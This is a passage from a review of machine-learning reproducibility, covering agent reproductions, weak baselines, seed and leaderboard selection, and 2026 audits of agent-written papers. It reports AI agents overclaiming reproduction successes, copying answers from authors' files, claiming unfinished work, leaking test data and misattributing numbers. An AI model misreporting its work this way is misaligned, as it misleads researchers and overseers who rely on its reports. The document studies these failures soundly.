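RECLAIM therefore gives a lower bound on the share of these results that are reproducible. The bound is probably well below the true share, since the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, and each agent had only one try per paper. Comparing the 15% with Raff's 64% also doesn't show that people are four times better at reproducing papers, because the papers, the time available and the test for success all differed.

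Human teams also do much worse when they have to reconstruct more of the work. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they had to work out how the data had been cleaned and which participants had been excluded. A steep fall in RECLAIM therefore isn't by itself a sign of poor agents, since part of it would be expected when papers leave out details.

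Mistakes by the reproducer can also produce false successes. In nine RECLAIM attempts, the agent reported a number it had found in the authors' files. Dong and colleagues cite a test on social science papers in which agents sometimes copied the answer from the paper when missing files kept them from computing it. RECLAIM's auditor, another language model, traced every reported number to the run that produced it and gave no credit for copying. The agents claimed 128 successes, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed.

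The auditor can also be wrong. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing its verdicts, and the F1 score between their verdicts and the auditor's was 0.82. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

### Asking the authors

One way to find out why a reproduction failed is to ask the authors, who know things about the experiment that aren't in the paper. Dong and colleagues did this before publication for all 36 papers accepted at a small 2026 conference, STAI-X. Authors first filled in a checklist giving the command that produces each table and figure, how long it takes and how much of the result an outsider could reproduce. An agent running GPT-5.5 then had 30 minutes to try to reproduce each of the 133 tables and figures. Human reviewers had to approve each complaint before it went to the authors, who had to resolve it for their paper to appear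 in the proceedings.

The agent failed to produce any output for 85 of the 133 results. For 68 of these, it decided that the authors did not need to respond, usually because the full experiment needed more time than the agent had or because the authors had already explained the limitation. Of the 48 results where the code ran, three had a mismatch or incomplete output that required a response. The resulting 20 complaints concerned ten papers. Counting every missing output as a failed reproduction would have given a failure rate of 64%, but only 15% of the results led to a complaint.

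Fourteen of the 20 complaints concerned missing code, and nine of those involved a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, five explained what outsiders should expect to reproduce, and two revised the manuscript. A second agent recommended closing 15 complaints. It had run the code successfully for only nine of them, and for the other six it had only confirmed that the missing files were now there. It was wrong to recommend keeping one of the remaining five open, because a reviewer found the supposedly missing calculation elsewhere in the code. Reviewers closed all 20 complaints, though some of the numbers remain unverified.

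Authors' explanations can also lead a checker away from a real error. Dong and colleagues ran the audit again on the ten papers, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent asked for a fix in 58% of its assessments with the completed checklists, compared with 72% with the blank ones. Part of this drop was intended, because the agent no longer complained about limits that the authors had disclosed. But one completed checklist told the agent to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents that had it did so. An agent with a blank checklist went back to the code that generated the data and found a threshold different from the one in the paper, which following the authors' instructions would not have exposed.

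### A second team

Another way to separate the causes is to have two teams independently try to reproduce the same papers. Suppose a share r of papers is reproducible from the released materials, and a team succeeds on such a paper with probability s. Each team then reproduces a share r × s of all papers, and both succeed on r × s². Dividing the second share by the first gives s. If each team reproduces 30% of papers, and both succeed on 20%, s is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 67%, and r is 0.30 ÷ 0.67, or 45%. With only one team, the 30% success rate could be mistaken for the share of papers that are reproducible.

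This calculation assumes that the teams fail independently and never report a false success. Two teams that use the same language model will tend to fail on the same papers, which makes the estimate of s too high and the estimate of r too low. The calculation also doesn't distinguish wrong papers from vague ones, because both teams will fail if a paper omits a detail that only its authors can supply.

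Disagreements between teams are useful even without the calculation. In a reply to ProCreations, who came second in the ICML event, a commenter tallied the published verdicts and found 405 claims marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. ProCreations had marked 267 claims as falsified, and other agents had verified 142 of them. The same language model had judged every logbook.

One of these claims was a mathematical corollary whose stated range for a parameter ends at 2/3. ProCreations tested that endpoint at 60 model widths and found that the claim failed there. The other agent tested four smaller values at three widths, attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence and recorded the claim as verified. The judge had accepted both because the evidence in each logbook supported that logbook's conclusion. Comparing the two logbooks shows that only ProCreations had tested the claim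 as written.

Nobody would have noticed the conflict if only one agent had picked that paper, and most human reproductions aren't repeated by a second team either. The ML Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event for reproductions that dates back to 2018, lists 16 accepted papers for this year's NeurIPS in *MLRC 2026* (2026). At that scale, an agent is likely to be the only second team that most machine learning papers get.

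## Weak baselines, chosen seeds and overfitted leaderboards

A paper's numbers can be reproducible and its conclusion still wrong, for example when a new method won only because its inventors tuned it and not the old one. Finding out which method is better requires comparing them again under the same conditions. Researchers have done this in several areas of machine learning, and many of the claimed improvements shrank or disappeared.

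Weak baseline methods, hand-picked seeds and repeated leaderboard entries distort results in the same way. One side of a comparison gets more tries than the other, and readers see only its best try.

### Why extra tries produce a win

Suppose again that two bird classifiers are equally good and that their scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the researcher reports the best of ten runs for the new one and a single run for the old one, the new one leads by 0.77 points on average.

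To see where that figure comes from, suppose a share F of all runs fall below some score. Ten independent runs all fall below it with probability F^10, which is one half when F is 0.933. The best of ten therefore has an even chance of landing in the top 6.7% of runs. On a bell curve, the top 6.7% starts 1.5 standard deviations (0.75 points here) above the mean. The average for the best of ten is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations or 0.77 points, because the best run occasionally scores much higher.

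The new classifier also wins about 91% of the time, because ten of the eleven runs belong to it and all eleven, being of equal quality, are equally likely to score highest.

| Tries for the new method, against one for the old | Average lead (standard deviations) | Average lead (points) | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 83% |
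| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 96% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 98% |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few tries. Five tries give a lead of 0.58 points, while going from ten to sixty adds only 0.39. A researcher can therefore get a misleading result after only a few tries.

The table assumes that the tries are independent. If the variants share most of their code and make many of the same mistakes, their scores will be correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the best one's expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because selection benefits only from the variation they don't share. At a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten leads by 0.39 points instead of 0.77.

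The same arithmetic applies to tuning, but the spread is usually wider, since settings tend to matter more than seeds. If scores across reasonable settings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of sixty settings beats a typical one by about 2.3 points. Unlike a lucky seed, a good setting keeps its advantage when someone retrains the classifier or tests it on new photographs, so the tuned program really is better. But it is a mistake to credit the new method with the gain from tuning, because the old method might have gained as much from the same effort.

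A company that privately enters 27 versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best one is in a similar position. Part of its lead comes from real differences in quality between the versions, and part comes from luck. The same arithmetic applies to a research agent that keeps its best run.

### Tuning the old methods as well

In 2017, when language models were much smaller than today's, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom of DeepMind published an early test for weak baselines, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. It compared an older design, the LSTM of 1997, with two newer ones. The usual score for such models is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank, a 2016 paper had reported a perplexity of 65.4 for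 one of the newer designs, the recurrent highway network. The best earlier LSTM of similar size had scored 69.0.

Melis and colleagues tuned every design with the same automatic tuner and held model size fixed. The LSTM reached 58.3, the highway network 62.2, and the other newer design, found by automated search, 59.7. Tuning had improved the highway network by about 3 points and the LSTM by almost 11, which reversed their order. They attribute this to the highway network's inventors having already tuned it more heavily than anyone had tuned its rivals, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development".

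Melis and colleagues also measured how much tuning alone affects scores. An LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on a different text collection, Wikitext-2. After tuning on Wikitext-2, an LSTM of the same size and depth scored 65.9. That difference of about 10 points is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs at that size when all were tuned on Wikitext-2 (65.9 against 75.6). On a third dataset, however, the three designs scored nearly the same, and the highway network's published score was slightly better than any that Melis and colleagues obtained, probably because they trained for only about a tenth as long. They also couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs.

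A more extreme case comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest films, articles or products. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers proposing neural networks for this task. They found 18 and could run the code of seven. They reran each of the seven with its original data and scoring method, then compared it with simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those the user already liked, trying 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural networks often scored worse than at least one simple method.

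One of those networks came from a 2018 paper that reported it beat every rival on three datasets. The paper gave the best settings for its own method but did not explain how the others were tuned. On one of the datasets, Epinions, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the network put the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while showing every user the same list of popular items did so 54% of the time. The original paper did not include that simpler method. On the other two datasets, tuned simple methods beat the network on every measure.

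In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, the same group (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) later widened the search to 26 papers from six conferences and could run 12 of them. They also included more of the established non-neural methods and tried 50 combinations of settings for each. Eleven of the 12 networks lost to simpler methods, and the remaining one was clearly better on only one dataset.

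These studies partly reverse the usual imbalance in tuning, since the old methods were tuned afresh while nearly all the networks kept their published settings. This seems fair because those settings were chosen for the same datasets, but a new search might have improved some of them. The 14 papers that could not be run may also differ from the 12 that could.

In metric learning, weak baselines spread because papers copied them. Metric learning aims to turn images into lists of numbers so that similar images end up close together, which is useful for image search. Papers claimed improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss, two methods from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the old methods' poor scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs and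 set one key parameter to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the old methods again.

Other changes made the new methods look better. A widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger underlying network than its rivals. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, that network scores 48.7% before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for the rivals' network. The code for a 2019 paper included a detail that raised accuracy by 2 points, according to a comment in the code, but the paper never mentioned it. Most papers in the area had no validation set. Researchers checked the test score at regular intervals during training and reported the highest one, so each new method got dozens of tries on the test data.

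Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 methods and one variant on the same network. They tuned each with 50 rounds of search on validation data and averaged ten final runs. On the bird photographs, the contrastive loss from 2006 was the most accurate at finding an image of the same species, at 68.1%. Newer methods did somewhat better elsewhere. On photographs of cars, the best one scored 85.5%, against 81.8% for the contrastive loss. Methods did improve somewhat between 2006 and 2019, but far less than the papers had claimed.

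### How common weak comparisons are

None of those studies can show what share of papers in a field make unfair comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) tried to count such papers in one part of physics in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Engineers predict how air or water will move by solving partial differential equations, usually with programs that divide space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to get an answer faster.

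McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard program. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard program. They then checked whether each of the 76 compared the two at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard program was efficient for that problem. The first condition matters because a standard program can also run faster on a coarser grid, so comparing a rough neural answer with a slow, very precise one doesn't show that the neural method is faster at the same accuracy.

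Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79%, failed at least one of these conditions. Two more may have failed, and 14 had a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim passed articles when they were unsure, so by their own standard 79% is more likely too low than too high. The figure covers only articles that claimed a win, and McGreivy and Hakim did the grading themselves.

An unfair comparison can still pick the right winner. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the articles, mostly highly cited ones, against stronger standard programs, and the standard program won in seven. One article claimed its neural network was 12 times faster, but it was 35 to 500 times slower in the rerun. In the most cited article, the speed-up shrank from up to 1,000 times to 7 times. If the ten were typical of the rest, which is doubtful given how they were chosen, around half of the 76 claimed wins would be false (70% of 79% is 55%).

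McGreivy and Hakim also looked for selective reporting, using a separate family of neural solvers that experts know to be slow. Of 60 randomly chosen articles on that family, only 8% gave a speed comparison in the abstract, against 80% of the 76 articles that claimed a win. They conclude that researchers highlight speed when it is good and omit it when it is bad. This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 76 articles were included only if they compared speed somewhere. Seven of the 60 articles on slow solvers also did so, and five of those seven (71%) put the comparison in the abstract, which is close to 80%. The remaining evidence is that the other 53 did not compare speed at all, but there is no matching figure for the faster solvers.

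Their other evidence of selective reporting is more persuasive. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

None of this shows what the researchers intended. Someone who spends months on a new method fixes its faults along the way, but has to decide separately to put the same effort into a rival method. McGreivy and Hakim point to good intentions combined with bad incentives, and to a lack of expertise, since choosing the fastest standard program for a given equation is hard even for specialists. Copying a low score from an earlier paper is careless but not necessarily dishonest. Three of the fluid articles are harder to excuse, because they reported a comparison with a weak program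 in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger one later in the text.

The 79% and the 11 in 12 are not estimates for machine learning as a whole. The researchers picked areas they knew, probably because they already suspected a problem there. A team that retunes the old methods and confirms the published ranking has a less interesting paper to write, so studies of weak baselines may be a selected sample. But Musgrave and colleagues list similar critiques from image classification, information retrieval, network pruning and image generation, so the fault is clearly widespread even though its overall rate is unknown. It is also almost certainly a human one, since nearly all the papers these teams examined predate ChatGPT.

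### Seeds

Researchers first worried seriously about seeds in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards and early luck can change everything it learns afterwards. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam and colleagues (2017) repeatedly ran one program with the same settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the results in two groups of five. On Half-Cheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run, the two averages could look like the results of two different programs. They also noted that several well-known code collections included tools for finding the best seed.

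Five runs are too few to reliably detect small differences between methods. The gap between two five-run averages has a standard deviation 0.63 times that of a single run, so two identical programs will differ by more than that about a third of the time. If a new method is better by half of the run-to-run standard deviation, a standard significance test needs about 63 runs of each method to detect the improvement four times out of five.

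Few researchers ran close to that many. Colas and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, report that an earlier review of reinforcement learning and all the papers it covered used five seeds or fewer. Some of those papers averaged only their best runs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also mentions several works that presented their top trials as performance gains. Averaging only the best runs still biases the result. The five best of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean, or 0.37 points in the bird example, which is about half the bias from reporting the single best run.

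*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2017), the review that Colas and colleagues cite, also has evidence that seeds aren't the largest source of variation. Henderson and colleagues ran two implementations of the same algorithm from different codebases, with networks of the same size, on a task with a simulated hopping robot. Over five runs each, one averaged 2,674 with a standard error of 227, and the other averaged 1,303 with a standard error of 89. On the running task, replacing one mathematical function inside the network raised the score from 1,939 to 3,041. Someone who compares a new algorithm with a poor implementation of an old one could therefore report a large gain, and running more seeds would only make that gain look more certain.

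Melis and colleagues found that retraining a model with the same seed gave almost as much variation as retraining it with different seeds, because the hardware doesn't always do calculations in the same order and the rounding errors differ. Together, the two sources of variation shifted perplexity by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank, and Melis and colleagues treated a gap of 1.0 between models as reliable. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) cites a study in which this kind of variation in widely used software libraries could change results by 10%.

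Scores vary less in image classification. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found that accuracy stayed fairly close to the mean as the seed changed. Picard still suspects that many published results are too high, because researchers can choose a lucky seed without meaning to. They change their code many times while developing a method, and even a change that makes no real difference alters the random numbers, so keeping the version that scores best amounts to choosing a seed. Picard did not measure this effect, but each such change does give researchers another chance at a high score.

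Readers can't judge how much luck contributed to a result unless the paper reports the spread between runs. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers gave no confidence intervals, even though many claimed improvements of only a few percentage points. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) also has no error bars, according to its checklist, and reports the best of three seeds for each method. One paper doesn't show how common this is now. Giving every method three tries raises each score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, which doesn't bias the comparison between methods but makes it noisier than a comparison of averages.

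### Leaderboards and private entries

The tries at a leaderboard can come from many teams, or one team can make them in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied private entries on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions of a model there without publishing the scores. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March.

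They then tried it themselves. Two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the 17-point gap between identical copies is within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company can still inflate its result by picking the best of several scores, because random error makes some of them too high. Each copy's score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is a little under 11 points, and the best of 27 identical, independently scored copies would be about 21 points too high.

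Arena's criticism of the simulation by Singh and colleagues is stronger. The simulated benefit of private testing depends on how much the versions differ in quality, and Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose this spread arbitrarily. They also report conflicting gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

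The lucky bonus also shrinks after a model's release, because new votes played no part in choosing the model and so are unbiased. When they make up half of the total, about half of the bonus remains. Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. With four models within 17 points of each other, an 11-point bonus could still be worth two or three places in the meantime.

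Arena also argues that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is a reasonable point for someone choosing a model to use. But it doesn't help someone who uses the ranking to compare how good two companies are at building models, when one company had 27 tries and the other had one. The programmer Simon Willison similarly complained that Arena's first reply didn't address the question of picking the best of many versions.

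Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several members of Singh's team disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product.

Private testing also gives a company more training data, because having more versions on the site lets it see more of the questions that visitors ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from none to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions like those on the site. Gains on other tasks were limited, which is consistent with overfitting. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

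### Winners that are partly lucky

Even without private testing, a leaderboard overstates how good its top model is, because that model is usually in first place partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks. When they recorded the scores, the leaderboard had 173 systems, with two tied for first at 79.2%.

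To estimate how much luck inflates the leader's score, Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranked the systems on that sample. They measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, and repeated this 5,000 times. After adjusting for the smaller sample size, they found that the leaders' scores were too high by 0.9 points, or between four and five of the 500 tasks.

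The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may have been real improvements, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in a leading group that the test can't reliably separate. Across 14 leaderboards, their correction to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the correction, they ranked systems on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. It reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

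*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how many private versions a company could have tried before its lead stopped being convincing. Testing 27 related versions calls for the same statistical caution as testing 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are assumed to be. That similarity is hard to judge. In the paper's experiment, versions of one model agreed on most questions, with a correlation of 0.90 across all questions. The correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46, because the scores gave equal weight to a large test and a small one, and most of the chance variation came from the small one.

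Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, another public ranking of language models. They compared each model with the one directly below it, 394 pairs in all, and 391 of the gaps were too small to be statistically reliable, even assuming no private testing. Few people would claim that the model in 200th place is better than the one in 201st, so the top of the ranking matters more. The third-place model's lead would stop being convincing if its makers had tried three or more versions. First place would hold up against a large number of private versions only if their scores were highly correlated, and nobody outside the company can check that.

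### Tests that held up under heavy reuse

The best-known attempt to check whether years of competition on the same test data make scores meaningless found that they had not. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled photographs that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, took new photographs from the same sources, and ran a decade's worth of classifiers on them.

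Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and every classifier did worse on them than on the old ones, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The newest classifiers lost the least. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old photographs, because the newest classifiers built on the most years of tuning and so should have lost the most. A classifier that was one point better on the old photographs was on average 1.7 points better on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 1.1 points better on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly recover the old ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of the new photographs.

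*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, whose creators also saw no overfitting. As the paper's title suggests, one likely reason is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand entries amount to far fewer independent tries.

Luck also affects scores more on smaller tests. The best ImageNet classifier that Recht and colleagues tested scored 82.9% on the original photographs, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. A score of 79% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a margin of about 3.6 points, roughly nine times as wide. The 26-point gain on ImageNet, from 56.5% for an early neural network to 82.9%, is also too large for lucky selection to plausibly explain.

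Recht's results are less reassuring about small gains. The classifier ranked first on the old ImageNet photographs came third on the new ones, and the one ranked fourth came first. They had been 0.4 points apart on the old photographs, and both scored about 72.2% on the new ones. Ten years of human research on these tests had reliably separated good methods from bad ones but had not reliably ranked methods with similar scores, and a typical paper claims to have beaten a method with a similar score.

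## Errors found in papers and code written by agents

A research agent leaves behind its code, result files and logs, so an auditor can check its paper against the work it describes. Human authors rarely release that much. In several 2026 studies, researchers used these records to count agents' mistakes and found many. But they graded no human work, so the studies provide no human error rate for comparison.

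### Fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. Most of the problems are in computational science, such as quantum computing, plasma physics and chemistry. Only three are labeled "scientific machine learning", though several others involve training a model, for example to predict a molecule's energy.

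Each agent got the original paper with its code and data, a detailed task description, internet access and computing power chosen in consultation with the scientist. It had no time limit. If it stopped before judging its own paper complete, the researchers restarted it, for up to five rounds.

A paper had to meet three conditions. Integrity means that the agent did the work the paper describes and that the paper's numbers match the agent's logs. Completeness means that the paper comes with all the files the scientist asked for. Sufficiency means that the result reaches a standard the scientist set in advance. Lee and colleagues broke each condition into specific questions and gave the agents the requirements in the task description. The judge, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper and its files four times. A paper passed a question if it passed in at least three of the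 four gradings, and it met a condition only if it passed every question for that condition.

No paper met all three conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it on every paper. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient. Similarly, experts rejected both agent-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

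Some papers had more than one integrity failure. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 a reported number didn't match the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. In 23 papers the agent used held-out test data while developing its method, the same leakage that researchers have found in human work. Fifteen papers misreported the results of a baseline method. Only two papers contained numbers that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed results.

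Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a training log for each seed or a timestamped plan written before the final tests. Many human researchers would probably have no such plan either, but the agents had instructions to write one.

### A strict pass mark

A paper fails on integrity if it fails even one integrity question, so the 84% failure rate does not mean that 84% of what the agents wrote was false. The judge answered 2,376 integrity questions, about 17.6 per paper, and the papers failed 469 of them (20%).

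If an agent's faults are independent, the earlier formula for errors per paper gives a probability of q^17.6 that a paper has no faults, where q is the share of questions the agent passes. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of its questions, which predicts that 67% of its papers would have no faults, and the actual figure was 73%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%, which predicts 17%, and the actual figure was 27%. By the same formula, an agent has to pass about 96% of the questions for half of its papers to have no faults.

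A more lenient pass mark didn't help the weakest agents. When Lee and colleagues accepted any paper that passed 90% of the integrity questions, GPT-6 Astra rose to 13 accepted papers and the next two agents to nine each, but the other six still had none. Those six had passed between 54% and 67% of the questions.

### Misattributed or invented numbers

A number that contradicts the logs may be fabricated or misattributed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by searching the agent's files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 of the 135 papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Among the other 211, 158 had a proper source, 47 appeared in the files only as the result of something else, and six had no source.

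The raw counts make the agents look more accurate than they were, because the sample included extra numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Their corrected figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results had no proper source.

One agent reported a standard deviation as its method's error. Another reported the baseline's score as its own method's, and a third reported the result from a single seed as the average of three seeds. The judge's notes describe similar mistakes in the text, such as claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

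Searching an agent's files for a reported number misses most unsupported numbers, because a misattributed number is in the files under another heading. In the two labelled samples, the search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched for numbers they had deliberately made wrong, for example by changing 0.4583 to 0.4590, and found 88% of them, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any short one will match something.

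This also weakens the estimate that four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed. If an agent had invented a number, the same digits would probably have turned up in its files by chance, and a person checking it could have called it misattributed. The share of unsupported numbers with a match somewhere (47 of 53, or 89%) is almost identical to the 88% for the altered numbers. The better evidence for misattribution is that most of the matches came from closely related results and only a few from unrelated lines, such as a timer. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the labellers saw the three closest-looking entries for each number. The six numbers without a source aren't clear fabrications. Some seem to come from earlier papers, and others from calculations that the agent never saved.

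Alfaqeeh and colleagues then built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around its match in the files. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a value of 0.87487 labelled as half-chain entropy. The checker also looked for ten slightly altered versions of the number, and certified the original because none of them fitted the sentence as well. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the checker did not certify it because the closest match was a configuration setting.

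The checker worked on 99 papers. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 had a proper source. It certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the numbers it left out were also fine, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. The certified share is still useful for comparing agents.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Numbers per paper | Numbers certified |
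|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 28 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 104 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 151 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 179 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 104 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 140 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 236 | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 130 | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 159 | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, passing slightly more integrity questions than GPT-5.6 Sol even though the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have looked mainly at the headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers. Some had a proper source but appeared in sentences crowded with other numbers, and some the agent had calculated while writing and never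 saved.

GPT-6 Astra's papers averaged 28 numbers each, far fewer than the other models' papers, so it had fewer chances to get one wrong. That average comes from only four papers. The count of numbers can't fully explain the difference in pass rates, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 104 numbers per paper, yet six of Sol's papers passed and none of Opus 4.8's did.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into their papers directly from the result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution, and it would be easy to try.

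### A second judge

The judge in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, was the same model as the best-scoring agent, and language models sometimes favour their own writing. To test for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same questions. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers, and Claude passed seven of the other eight.

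The absolute failure rate is therefore quite uncertain. If Claude treated all 135 papers as it treated these 30, it would fail about 84 of them instead of 114, which is still most of them. This extrapolation is rough because the researchers chose the 30 partly to include papers that had passed.

The ranking was more robust. Claude also found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, which failed 1.3% of its integrity questions, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's agents and 23.9% for the openly available models. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore unlikely to be due only to favouritism. Compared with the first judge, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

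Nobody has settled which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review three agent-written papers each, without knowing which agent had written which. The judge's findings matched all 41 of their comments on whether the papers had reached the goal, and 83% of the weaknesses they raised that the judge's questions covered. But the scientists were reading papers, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge is right about integrity failures, most of which show up only when someone compares a paper with the code and logs.

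### Flaws that agents noticed and left in

*Into the Unknown* mostly grades the work an agent submits. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents produce that work in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks, withheld the papers' findings, and ran eight combinations of model and agent software on each task. Experts read full records of the runs and listed the kinds of failure they saw until they found no new ones, ending with 45. An AI judge with access to each run's files then checked all 800 runs for these failures.

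The judge recorded 12,712 failures, or about 16 per run. Compared with human experts on 50 of the runs, it had 85% precision and 81% recall. Correcting for both raises the average only to about 17.

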